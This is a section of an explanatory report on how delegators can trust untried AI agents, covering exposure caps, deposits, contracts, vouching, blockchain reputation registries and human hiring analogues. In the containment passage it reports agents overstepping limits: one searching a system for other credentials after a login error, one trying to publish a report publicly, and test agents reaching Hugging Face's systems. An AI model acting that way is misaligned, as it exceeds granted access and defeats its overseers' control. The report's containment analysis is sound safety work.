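### Tasks that should never be trials

Some tasks are never suitable for an untried agent. The clearest cases are those where the worst loss is both large and irreversible, such as deleting a company's only copy of a database or sending a large payment. Tasks that require access to much more than the task itself, such as administrator rights or a store of passwords, are also unsuitable. So are tasks that could harm someone who hasn't agreed to the trial, such as a patient, even if the delegator expects to lose little. A task whose result nobody can judge also makes a poor trial, since the delegator takes the risk and learns nothing.

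In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56 percent would never give it administrator rights, and 23 percent would never let it delete files. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety floors, checks that no agent may skip in areas such as payments and health data, however good its record.

These exclusions needn't rule out much work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, though its own model made the classifications. But if each action independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 actions has a 55 percent chance of including at least one. The delegator can keep any irreversible step for itself and let the untried agent do the rest.

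All of these limits depend on containment. If the orchestrator gives an agent an account with $20 in it, the agent can spend only $20, but an agent told to spend no more than $20 could still spend more. An agent can exceed its instructions without being malicious. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched the system for other credentials to use. In another case at the company, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

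Tests need containment as much as real work does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A delegator should therefore calculate its exposure from everything the agent could reach if it ignored its instructions. If this exposure exceeds the limit, the delegator should reduce the agent's access before the trial begins.

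## Deposits, contracts, vouching and the problem of cheap identities

A cap on exposure limits what an agent can take under one name, but an agent that returns under a new name can take the same amount again. A delegator that sees an unfamiliar name can't tell a real newcomer from a bad agent it has already dismissed.

Whitewashing also hurts honest newcomers, who lose work because of what other agents did. Suppose honest newcomers succeed 90 percent of the time and returning bad agents succeed 30 percent of the time. If a third of all new names belong to returning agents, the right prior for a new name is a 70 percent chance of success.

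### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that if new identities are free, a community has to treat newcomers worse than established members, or people can gain by cheating.

Suppose an established translator earns $10 a task, and a new one earns $6 for each of its first five tasks. Starting again under a new name then costs 5 × $4, or $20. A translator that could gain $15 by cheating once will keep its name, but one that could gain $50 will cheat, start again and end up $30 better off. The period of lower pay would have to last 13 tasks to deter that translator, and 125,000 tasks to deter an agent from selling a $500,000 design.

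Honest newcomers also pay the $20, which is 1 percent of normal earnings for an agent that stays for 200 tasks and 20 percent for one that stays for ten.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

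If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single betrayal, but then one accident would end cooperation for good.

A convention in which established players sometimes cheat newcomers keeps working even when players make mistakes. Newcomers put up with being cheated until they are established themselves. If 10 percent of players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of rounds, and the average player loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does substantially better.

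Their result also favours discounts over small first tasks. When a newcomer does a full-sized job at a discount, the client gains what the newcomer gives up, whereas nobody gains the value lost when the newcomer is given only low-value work. However, the model assumes that players are equally able and differ only in how they choose to behave, so a delegator that also worries about incompetence still has a good reason to start with small tasks.

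A community could charge an entry fee instead, but the same fee affects rich and poor members differently. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters 100 times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A fee that deters the wealthy from cheating has to be above 100, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 over its whole time in the community, so even honest poor players would stay away.

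### Why one identity per person doesn't work for software

In a Sybil attack, an operator uses many names at once, rather than one after another as in whitewashing. If an orchestrator lets every new agent put $20 at risk, an operator with 100 names can put $2,000 at risk on the same day. The operator can also use the names to praise one another, or take the same test under each name until one passes by luck.

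A community of people can limit each member to one identity without publicly revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who a person is and signs a pseudonym for them without seeing it, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. It signs only one pseudonym per person in each community. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each gets one virtual identity.

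Software agents can't show up in person to prove that they are distinct. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an attacker can copy a model and register valid identities for the copies at negligible cost. A fingerprint of the model's weights doesn't solve this, because two agents built from the same release have the same fingerprint, and an operator could alter the weights slightly to get a new fingerprint for essentially the same agent.

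Ramil and colleagues therefore combine the fingerprint with a cryptographic key, measurements of the agent's behaviour and a signed credential that links the agent to a responsible human owner. The credential limits what the agent may do and for how long. The behavioural measurements are meant to reveal whether the agent's model has been swapped. For example, an agent documented as answering within 200 milliseconds would trigger a warning if it took 220. A replacement model with similar speed and refusal rates could pass unless the system also measured something that had changed.

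The link to an owner is the most useful part for a delegator, who can then apply dues and exposure limits to all of an owner's agents together, so 100 new names from one owner still put only $20 at risk. An owner can still borrow other people's names or set up several companies, so the link makes extra identities more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

### Deposits

A delegator can also ask a newcomer for a deposit and keep some or all of it if the work fails. The agent can't avoid that loss by changing its name, because the delegator already has the money.

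A deposit can also separate good agents from bad ones before they do any work. Suppose an agent earns $10 for a success and pays $40 for a failure. If its chance of success is p, it expects to make

10p − 40(1 − p)

An agent can expect to profit only if its chance of success, p, is above 0.8, so an agent that knows its own ability and wants to make money will refuse the job if p is lower. If newcomers' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, those that accept succeed 90 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for all newcomers. The delegator therefore learns about an agent's ability from its decision, without a test.

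In the translation example, the newcomer charges $60 and a failure costs the orchestrator $1,000, so the newcomer was worth hiring only if its prior was above 0.91. Suppose the orchestrator pays nothing for a failed translation and keeps a $607 deposit. The newcomer breaks even at a success rate of 91 percent. The deposit covers part of the orchestrator's loss, so the orchestrator does better than with the incumbent if the newcomer's success rate is above 73 percent.

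These figures assume that the delegator detects every failure. When it misses one, it returns the deposit and pays the agent for bad work. The table shows the effect when the agent gets $10 for work that looks successful and loses $40 for each detected failure.

| Share of failures detected | Success rate at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 80 percent |
| 75 percent | 73 percent |
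| 50 percent | 60 percent |
| 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 20 percent | 0 percent |

If the delegator catches only half of the bad work, it has to raise the penalty from $40 to $90 to keep out agents that succeed less than 80 percent of the time. But a higher penalty makes false accusations more damaging. Even under the original terms, a perfect agent makes no money if the delegator wrongly rejects 20 percent of good work. A delegator that keeps forfeited deposits also has a reason to call good work bad, so the agent may insist that somebody else judge it. According to Friedman and Resnick, the disadvantage of a bond compared with an entry fee is that a bond needs a central authority to judge behaviour.

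Overconfident agents also weaken the screen. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time but believes its rate is 90 percent accepts because it expects to earn $5 a job, but it actually loses $10 a job on average. Its operator may eventually notice, but by then the delegator's first few jobs will have gone wrong. This seriously limits how well the screen works for current AI models, which tend to overestimate their abilities.

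A capable newcomer may not be able to afford the deposit. Suppose a translator does 20 contracts a month and each delegator holds the $607 deposit for six months, in case a mistake comes to light. The translator needs about $73,000 in deposits for a business that brings in at most $1,200 a month. The delegator could instead build up the deposit by holding back part of each payment, but the agent would then have little to lose on its first jobs, when the delegator knows least about it.

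A deposit deters deliberate cheating only when the gain from cheating is smaller than everything the agent would lose. A $607 deposit does little to protect a $500,000 design. Deposits also cost a patient attacker less than entry fees would, because the attacker can create 100 identities, behave well under each for a while, and get all the deposits back.

### A contract for an average agent

The right payments depend on how good the agent is and how it responds to incentives, and the delegator knows neither about a newcomer. In *Representative Agents and the Contract Negotiation Cold Start Problem*, Cerutti, Burnett and Oren suggest starting with a contract designed for an average agent and adjusting it later.

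In their model, an agent chooses how much effort to put in. More effort costs the agent more but usually improves its chance of success. The average agent's chance of each outcome at each level of effort is the average across the society. For example, suppose that at medium effort, 60 percent of agents each have a 40 percent chance of success, 30 percent have a 45 percent chance and 10 percent have a 50 percent chance. The average agent then has a 42.5 percent chance of success at medium effort.

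They then use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints, to find the contract with the lowest total payments across the possible outcomes. The average agent must expect to do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. The contract must pay more for better outcomes, and each payment must stay between limits based on the agent's costs and on how much the agent values each outcome for its own sake. If a real agent refuses, the delegator raises the payments by the smallest possible step and offers the contract again.

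Cerutti and colleagues compared this contract with three other starting points: the lowest contract allowed, a random one, and one chosen from a sample of possible contracts. They also tested a version that calculated the average from a sample of agents instead of the whole society. They simulated societies of 100 agents with low, mixed or high ability, running ten societies of each kind 50 times each. They counted how many times the delegator had to raise its offer before an agent accepted.

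Starting from the lowest contract took 32 to 47 steps on average, with the most in societies of poor agents. The random contract took fewer, and the sampled contract fewer still. Both versions of the average-agent contract took 0 to 8 steps in every kind of society. In the version that used the whole society, the researchers deliberately distorted the average agent's abilities by up to 0.2, so the method doesn't seem to need a precise average.

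This is weaker support than it looks, because the experiment measured only how soon agents accepted, not how well they worked or how much the delegator paid. Agents would accept an extremely generous contract in zero steps. The procedure also works against the screening that makes deposits useful. Worse-than-average agents should refuse a contract that only just satisfies the average agent. A delegator worried about bad newcomers would welcome those refusals, but the delegator in this experiment responds to them by offering more money.

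Their contract also depends on knowing the average, and Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that working it out without prior knowledge is itself a cold-start problem. The contract therefore suits a newcomer in an established market better than a market where every agent is new.

### Combining incentives with monitoring

*Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011) studies a delegator that can combine its trust in an agent with several kinds of control. The delegator can pay according to the outcome, or pay to monitor the agent's effort and reward that effort directly. It can also consider how a good or bad report would affect the agent's later earnings. If no option is worth the risk, it keeps the task.

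An agent's result on one job affects how much it can charge for the next, because delegators compare agents by the fee they expect to waste, which is the fee times the chance of failure. Suppose the best competitor's expected waste is $20. A newcomer with an estimated success rate of 0.5 can then charge at most $40. Under the trust formula, one success raises its estimated success rate to 0.67 and its maximum fee to $60, while one failure lowers them to 0.33 and $30. This gives the agent a reason to work well even if the current job pays the same whether it succeeds or fails, so the delegator can offer smaller bonuses and penalties.

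Free identities would undermine this incentive. A newcomer that fails can return under another name and ask for $40 again instead of $30. An agent with an estimate of 0.8 has more to lose by changing its name, since it could then ask for only $40 instead of $100.

Burnett and colleagues simulated 40 delegators and 500 candidates over 500 rounds. The agents met in temporary groups lasting five rounds, and each agent had a 1 percent chance per round of being replaced by a newcomer. Before payments, a success was worth 12 to the delegator and a failure cost it 1. Monitoring cost 2.

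| Options available to the delegator | Delegator's average gain |
|---|---|
| Trust alone | 1.8 |
| Outcome-based pay without monitoring | About 0 |
| Outcome-based pay and monitoring | About 2.4 by the end |
| Outcome-based pay, monitoring and reputational incentives | About 3.6 |

Outcome-based pay did worse than trust alone because the delegator had to know how each agent's effort affected its results, and without monitoring the delegator never learned this. A delegator that doesn't understand an agent may therefore do better by paying it a fixed fee than by designing elaborate incentives.

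In the experiment, delegators monitored heavily at first and less as they learned, but they never stopped because new agents kept arriving. This result supports paying for close observation early, though the agents didn't change names to escape a bad report. In an open market, the gain from reputational incentives would probably be smaller.

### Vouching

A newcomer without a record or a deposit may know someone who will vouch for it. The value of that recommendation depends on what the voucher loses if the agent fails. A voucher that earns $5 for each recommendation and pays $50 if the agent fails makes money on average only when the agent's chance of success is above 90 percent. If it paid nothing for failures, it would make money by recommending any agent.

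| Who vouches | What it can lose if the agent fails |
|---|---|
| An earlier client that writes a reference | Usually very little |
| A tester that signs a certificate | Credibility and future customers |
| An agency or operator with a good record | Part of its own reputation |
| A developer that accepts liability | The damages, up to an agreed limit or its assets |
| An insurer | The payout |

An agent can carry references from one marketplace to another, which helps if the new delegator can't look up its record. But the agent chooses which references to show. An agent that succeeds at six jobs in ten can present six excellent references and leave out the other four clients. Signatures on the six references don't reveal the missing ones. Ramil and colleagues let an agent disclose only some of its attributes, to protect privacy. The delegator should therefore ask for a count of all the agent's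 jobs, signed by someone who would know the total.

A developer can vouch for its own agent by agreeing to pay for the damage if the agent fails. This works like a deposit without tying up money in advance, so it suits a new agent from an established company. It protects the delegator much less when the developer is unknown, because a promise to pay $500,000 is worth little from a company with $5,000. A credential that names the responsible owner helps the delegator find out who should pay, but it doesn't ensure that the owner can pay.

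Insurance lets the delegator rely on someone else's judgement and money. Suppose an insurer charges $80 to cover the full $1,000 loss from a failed translation. The newcomer then costs $140 ($60 plus the $80 premium), compared with an expected $150 for the incumbent, so the orchestrator can hire the newcomer without estimating its ability. The premium also gives the orchestrator information about the newcomer, since an insurer that wants to make a profit would offer it only if it thought the chance of failure was below 8 percent.

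The insurer needs a prior too. If it knew nothing about the newcomer and used 0.5, it would have to charge at least $500. But an insurer that expects to cover the same agent for many delegators can afford tests that none of them would pay for alone. Its main difficulty is that agents built on the same model can fail together. One mistranslated warranty term could produce a claim from every customer in the same week. Friedman and Resnick also note that insurance creates moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else bears the loss. An insurer can reduce this by leaving part of the loss with the agent's operator. Insurance also cannot undo some losses, such as the leak of a secret design.

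Vouching can also limit Sybil attacks if each agent that vouches caps the amount it is willing to risk. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments in open agent markets, uses such limits. Suppose honest agents are willing to risk a total of $500 on a group of identities that one attacker controls. The attacker can add 1,000 more identities and have them vouch for one another without limit, but the honest agents still risk only $500 in total. The same rule would also exclude an honest newcomer that no established agent knows.

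### How well a public registry works

ERC-8004 is an attempt to provide much of this in public, through three registries on a blockchain. The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings. The Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might put down a deposit and repeat the work, losing the deposit if its verdict is wrong, or it might provide a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the result.

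The Validation Registry could help newcomers most, because a checked piece of work is useful evidence even if no client has rated the agent. But Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three main blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026, so delegators had only identities and ratings to rely on.

The identities are easy to obtain and can be transferred. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* found that 394 wallets owned the first 10,000 agents, and ten of those wallets owned 51 percent. About 1,800 of the agents moved to another wallet in roughly the first two weeks. A bad agent could therefore buy a name with a good record instead of starting with an empty one. But most transfers may be harmless. Xiong and colleagues found a platform account on the Base blockchain that had received 6,975 identities and passed almost all of them to separate addresses.

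Almost anyone can leave a rating. The registry stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but an owner can get around this by putting a little money into a second wallet and rating from there. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7 to 100 percent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6 percent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment clients normally use to pay these agents.

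Ratings can also be almost any number, and the registry summarizes them with a simple average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one perfect rating would lift the typical agent above 90. That rating would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the typical agent had received 70 cents in payments. A new identity with a good rating is therefore far cheaper than the $20 identity in the earlier example.

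To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and grouped wallets with a common source. This method flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, since a platform might fund wallets for unrelated customers. *AgentValve* describes the flagged reviewers only as members of "candidate coordinated campaigns." But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and tags to one agent after another, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

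Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged reviewers' ratings typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A delegator therefore can't correct for manipulation by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of reviewers funded from the same source. They also suggest that reviewers put up a deposit, which they would lose if their rating were successfully disputed. These changes would make manipulation harder, but an operator could still pay its own agent from another wallet and recover the money, minus fees. A deposit might also discourage honest clients from writing the first reviews that a newcomer needs. The researchers leave the effect on new agents to future work.

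### AgentReputation's approach to newcomers

*AgentReputation*, the proposal for software-engineering marketplaces, addresses some of these weaknesses by recording how each result was checked. In Chishti's example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks, 92 percent of them successfully according to automated tests, and another has done 30 security audits, 85 percent of them successfully according to expert reviewers. For an important security audit, the system ignores the debugging record and favours the second agent. It might accept the first agent only with a larger deposit.

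Agents in this system put up collateral and can lose it for poor work. A bad result also lowers their reputation for that kind of task and leads to stricter checks later. The system keeps detailed evidence in ordinary storage and a cryptographic fingerprint of it on a blockchain, so no single operator can secretly alter or delete the record.

Chishti presents this as a design and reports no experiments. Chishti lists the cold start as an unsolved problem and suggests asking newcomers for higher deposits, restricting them to isolated tasks or letting them prove themselves on demonstrations, but leaves the right balance to future research. Higher deposits would exclude capable newcomers who lack money, and isolated tasks and demonstrations, like other tests, reveal little about honesty.

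## How human organisations take on newcomers

Employers gave work to people without track records, and hospitals let new doctors treat patients, long before anyone delegated to software. Researchers have studied how well these organisations' methods work, but some of the methods depend on facts about people that aren't true of AI agents.

### Choosing among applicants

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, which is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores do not predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

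For more than two decades, the standard figures for how well hiring methods predict performance came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that most methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new figures side by side. The table shows six of the methods. In about one setting in ten, a method's validity would fall below the "low end". The last column converts the 2022 figure into the chance that the higher scorer of two applicants turns out to be the better worker, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves.

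| Method | 1998 validity | 2022 validity | Low end | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64 percent |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63 percent |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61 percent |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60 percent |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56 percent |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52 percent |

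In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers the same way. Such interviews predict job performance far better than open-ended conversations do. Years of experience, which many job advertisements ask for, predict it hardly better than chance.

Even the best method is weak on its own, and results vary a lot between employers. The validity of structured interviews typically ranges from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer a method with slightly lower average validity but a range that starts higher. Employers can also combine methods. A weighted combination of six common ones has a validity of 0.61, and leaving out the cognitive ability test lowers this only to 0.56, whereas the older figures implied a drop from 0.66 to 0.46. The smaller loss matters to American employers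 because cognitive tests show the largest average gap between Black and white applicants of any common method.

### The dispute over the new figures

The figures fell partly because of newer data and partly because of a change in how researchers correct for range restriction. Suppose a company hires only translators who score above 90 on a test. Its employees' scores hardly differ, so they can't explain much of the difference in the employees' work, even if the test would have separated good applicants from bad ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When the company hired people on the test score itself, the standard correction is

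corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores.

Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews calculated U from studies where employers had used the test to hire people, then applied it to all studies. But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had nearly always hired in some other way. These employees' scores would vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so a large correction would exaggerate the test's validity.

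Critics replied that existing employees are a restricted group too, whatever method the employer used to choose them. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, agree that this can happen, but calculate that the effect is large only if the old method and the new test correlate at about 0.7 or more, and different hiring methods usually correlate at 0.5 or less.

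The sharpest disagreement is about cognitive ability. The 1998 figure relied on data from a test battery used by the US Employment Service, in which applicants' scores appeared to be 50 percent more spread out than employees' scores. Sackett and colleagues repeated the calculation on a newer set of about 38,000 people and found a difference of only 6 percent. Using another team's re-analysis of the older data, they got 16 percent. If the correlation among employees were 0.25, the formula above would raise it to 0.36 with the 50 percent figure, to 0.29 with the 16 percent figure and to 0.26 with the 6 percent figure. (The real corrections are more complicated, because these employers hadn't hired people on the test.)

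The newer data seem to favour the lower estimate. A preliminary review of 113 studies from this century found an even lower validity for cognitive tests, 0.23, although critics suspect that it over-represents studies designed to promote rival tests. Sackett and colleagues checked for this bias and found no sign of it. The dispute matters less for choosing between the methods in the table, because work samples and structured interviews have much higher validity than years of experience in both sets of figures.

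### What employers learn after hiring

An employer that can't judge a newcomer's ability may rely on education instead, much as a delegator relies on a learned stereotype. If so, education should affect wages less as the employer sees how well the person works.

*Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) tested whether employers gradually discover workers' ability. It used a survey that followed young Americans from 1979 and included their scores on a military aptitude test, which employers generally didn't see. If employers do discover ability, wages should increasingly follow the test scores. Education should also lose some of its effect on wages, because employers had been using it as a proxy for ability.

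The data covered 2,976 men and 21,058 yearly observations up to 1992. The table gives the estimated effects on wages.

| Difference between workers | On entering the labour market | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of education | 8.6 percent | 6.1 percent |
| A test score one standard deviation higher | About 0 | 7.2 percent |

The wages of a worker's sibling, another clue to ability that employers rarely have, showed the same pattern. At first they did not predict the worker's own wage, but after ten years, a worker whose sibling earned 10 percent more earned about 1.5 percent more.

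The growing effect of the test score is clearer than the shrinking effect of education. The fall in education's effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but meets it when the model also includes the siblings' wages and the father's education. The test score's effect might also grow because abler workers get more training. Altonji and Pierret point out that training doesn't easily explain why education would matter less, but they can't fully separate its effects from those of employers learning about their workers.

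Altonji and Pierret also asked whether employers used race as a stereotype when setting wages. If they did, the wage gap between Black and white men with the same education and test scores should have been large at the start. The estimated gap was zero at the start, though with a wide margin of error, and about 12 percent after ten years. Altonji and Pierret take this as evidence that employers made little use of race to predict productivity when setting wages. They warn that discrimination in training or promotion could also have caused the growing gap. Their study doesn't cover hiring decisions, and wage data leave out anyone whom every employer rejects.

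A change to Danish university grades provides a cleaner test. In 2007, Denmark replaced its grading scale and converted students' existing grades to the new one. A student with grades of 8 and 10 and a student with two 9s both averaged 9.0 on the old scale. After the conversion, the first averaged 8.5 and the second averaged 7.0, although neither student's performance had changed.

*Grades and Employer Learning* (Hansen, Hvidman and Sievertsen, 2021) followed 3,813 graduates whose averages had changed in this way. Those who were lucky in the conversion earned more for the first two years after graduation, but the effect was no longer detectable by the third. Luck mattered most for graduates with little work experience or without a parent who had a degree, who presumably had less other evidence to offer. The wage advantage disappeared even for graduates who stayed at the same firm, so employers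 were correcting their own first impressions.

Both studies fit the trust formula, in which the prior counts for less as outcomes accumulate. The Danish study gives stronger evidence that employers discard a misleading signal, because the differences in grades were unrelated to ability.

### Trust in temporary teams

People have to trust some newcomers before they can learn much about them. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and two nurses may meet for the first time an hour before an operation. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, call the trust that forms in such groups "swift trust". The members know little about each other, so they rely largely on roles and categories. The surgeon trusts the anaesthetist because anaesthetists in general know how to keep a patient alive.

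Later researchers looked for swift trust in online teams. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* reports case studies of teams whose members lived in different countries and worked on a shared project almost entirely through computers. Some seemed to develop swift trust, but it was fragile and temporary. *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust* found that a member's trust had a direct effect early in a team's life, but that its effects depend on the situation. As members see more of one another's work, they rely on that evidence instead of their first impressions.

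This fragility makes sense if people start with a high prior but don't hold it firmly. If a delegator has a prior of 0.9 with the weight of two imaginary jobs, one failure lowers its trust to 0.6. With a weight of 20 jobs, the same failure lowers it only to 0.86. A team whose trust collapses after one missed deadline may have had very little evidence behind that trust.

The online teams are an imperfect test of the original idea. A surgical team has well-defined roles, and a medical school and a licensing body have already examined each member. People who meet on a shared project may have no such roles to rely on, so their trust could well be more fragile than a surgical team's.

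### Supervised practice in medicine

New doctors need to treat patients to learn enough, but hospitals can't let them learn by making unsupervised mistakes. In *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (2005), Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed dividing medical work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient or managing a routine birth. A trainee has a separate level of supervision for each activity.

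| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch |
| 2 | Do the activity with a supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Do it with a supervisor available nearby |
| 4 | Do it without supervision |
| 5 | Supervise others who do it |

A trainee can therefore be at level 4 for admitting patients and level 2 for births. On an ordinary shift, the supervising doctor decides how much the trainee may do in each case. A committee usually makes the formal decision to raise a trainee's level, after considering several people's observations.

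One supervisor's judgement of a trainee is not very reliable, because supervisors differ in strictness and see the trainee with different patients. The average of several judgements is more reliable. If a single judgement has a reliability of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means that assessments always rank trainees in the same order, the average of n independent judgements has a reliability of 0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)). This gives 0.5 for four judgements and 0.69 for nine.

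The reliability of an assessment also depends on what supervisors are asked. *Can I leave the theatre?* (Weller et al., 2014) analysed 338 assessments of trainee anaesthetists. Scores were much more reliable when supervisors rated how closely the trainee needed supervision than when they gave a conventional rating of performance. Adjusting for the difficulty of the case improved reliability further. Supervisors were also more willing to identify weak trainees when asked about supervision. Reliable scores can still be wrong, however. To find out whether trainees are ready, a hospital would have to follow what happens to their patients once the supervisor leaves.

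### Probation

Many employers begin with a probation period, during which they can easily dismiss a new employee. This lets them judge months of ordinary work, whereas a test measures how well someone performs when trying hard for a short time. Sackett and colleagues give the example of US Army research in which soldiers did tasks such as repairing a radio while an observer checked off each step. Most soldiers probably did their best, so the results measured what they could do, which may differ from what they did on an average day.

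But an employee on probation also knows that the employer is watching. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, studied 545 men and 313 women who had joined a large Italian bank. Absences rose significantly after the employees gained protection against dismissal at three months, particularly among the men.

Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, found a similar effect in reverse when Chicago made it easier for school principals to dismiss teachers on probation. Annual absences fell by about 10 percent, though part of the fall may have come from a change in which teachers worked there rather than from the same teachers making more effort. Absence is also a narrow measure, because an employee can attend every day and do little. Even so, the two studies suggest that an employer who judges people only during probation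 will somewhat overestimate how hard they will work afterwards.

### Hiring methods for AI agents

Work samples transfer best to AI agents, because an agent can do far more of them than a person can. If a human translator needs half a day per contract, the 299 clean trials that would establish a failure rate below 1 percent would take 150 working days. An agent could translate all 299 contracts in parallel in an afternoon. With a sample that large, a delegator doesn't have to rely on the modest predictive power of a short human work test. But a lawyer who spent 20 minutes checking each translation would need about 100 hours, so most of the time would go into checking.

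Sackett and colleagues note that work samples don't suit applicants who will learn the job after they are hired. An employer has to guess how such an applicant will perform after training, and cognitive tests are the best guide to that. This limitation matters less for AI agents, because a delegator can usually give an agent its instructions and glossary first, then test it as it will be used.

The usual questions in a structured interview do not work well for untried agents. An interviewer might ask an applicant to describe a time when they dealt with a difficult client, but an untried agent has no such experience, and a language model can easily invent a convincing story. The structure is still useful, so a delegator should give every candidate the same tasks and score them by the same rules.

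Years of experience are an even worse guide for AI agents than for people. A person usually learns something from each job, but many agents carry nothing over from one task to the next. To know how an agent's earlier tasks turned out, a delegator needs a record of the outcomes, not just the agent's age.

A delegator that checks its own test by comparing scores with performance only among the agents it hired will underestimate the test's usefulness, because of range restriction. But it also knows the scores of the agents it rejected, which reviewers of other people's studies often don't, so it can calculate the correction. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and his co-authors endorse correcting when this information is available. The delegator could also give a few low-scoring agents some low-stakes work and see how they do.

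The practice of judging candidates by general ability is harder to apply to AI agents. Employers have long experience of which human abilities go together. If a lawyer can draft a complex contract, her employer can safely assume that she can count its clauses or notice a missing page. General ability has some meaning for AI models too, since strong models tend to beat weak ones on many tasks, but people's sense of which tasks are easy doesn't carry over to them. For example, the incumbent translator's record on long contracts doesn't establish that it can make a ten-minute judgement about a supplier. A delegator therefore needs to test even the simple parts of a job.

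### Learning about agents that change

The main lesson from employer learning is that results should replace first impressions. A delegator can make this change faster than an employer, because an agent may finish more jobs in a week than an employee does in a year. But an agent's past results may also become outdated sooner, because it may be running on a new model within weeks, while the Danish graduates were still the same people after three years.

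The number of results that arrive before the agent changes therefore matters more than the time that passes. Suppose an agent's operator changes its model every seven weeks. A translator that handles 20 contracts a month completes about 32 before each change, so the prior makes up only 6 percent of the estimate in the trust formula. An orchestrator that buys 20 annexes a year gets about three results in that time, and the prior still makes up 40 percent. This orchestrator will always rely heavily on its first impression, so it has more reason to spend money on testing or to pay for results from other delegators.

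Swift trust transfers to AI agents only where somebody controls who may claim a role. The title "anaesthetist" is informative because working as one without qualifications is difficult and usually illegal. "Legal translator" would be as informative about an AI agent only if an independent tester had to approve each version of the agent before it could use the title.

### Supervising agents that can be copied

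Medicine sets a doctor's level separately for each activity, which suits AI agents and is close to the graduated authority that Tomašev and colleagues propose. A doctor may supervise others only after working safely alone, and a delegator could likewise grant an agent the right to sub-delegate only after all its other permissions. The anaesthetists' results suggest asking reviewers how closely they would need to watch an agent on its next job, instead of asking them to rate its last job out of five.

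A supervisor can watch only so many newcomers, a limit management researchers call the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegators need to know how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors. An orchestrator could start 1,000 agents in a minute, while a hospital department takes on a few trainees at a time.

Supervision also works better if the newcomer speaks up. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a difference in status large enough to hinder communication. A junior doctor may be afraid to question a senior doctor's instruction. An AI agent may accept a bad instruction because its training has made it too agreeable. Telling it to speak up may help, but the delegator should test whether it does by including a few instructions that a competent agent ought to question.

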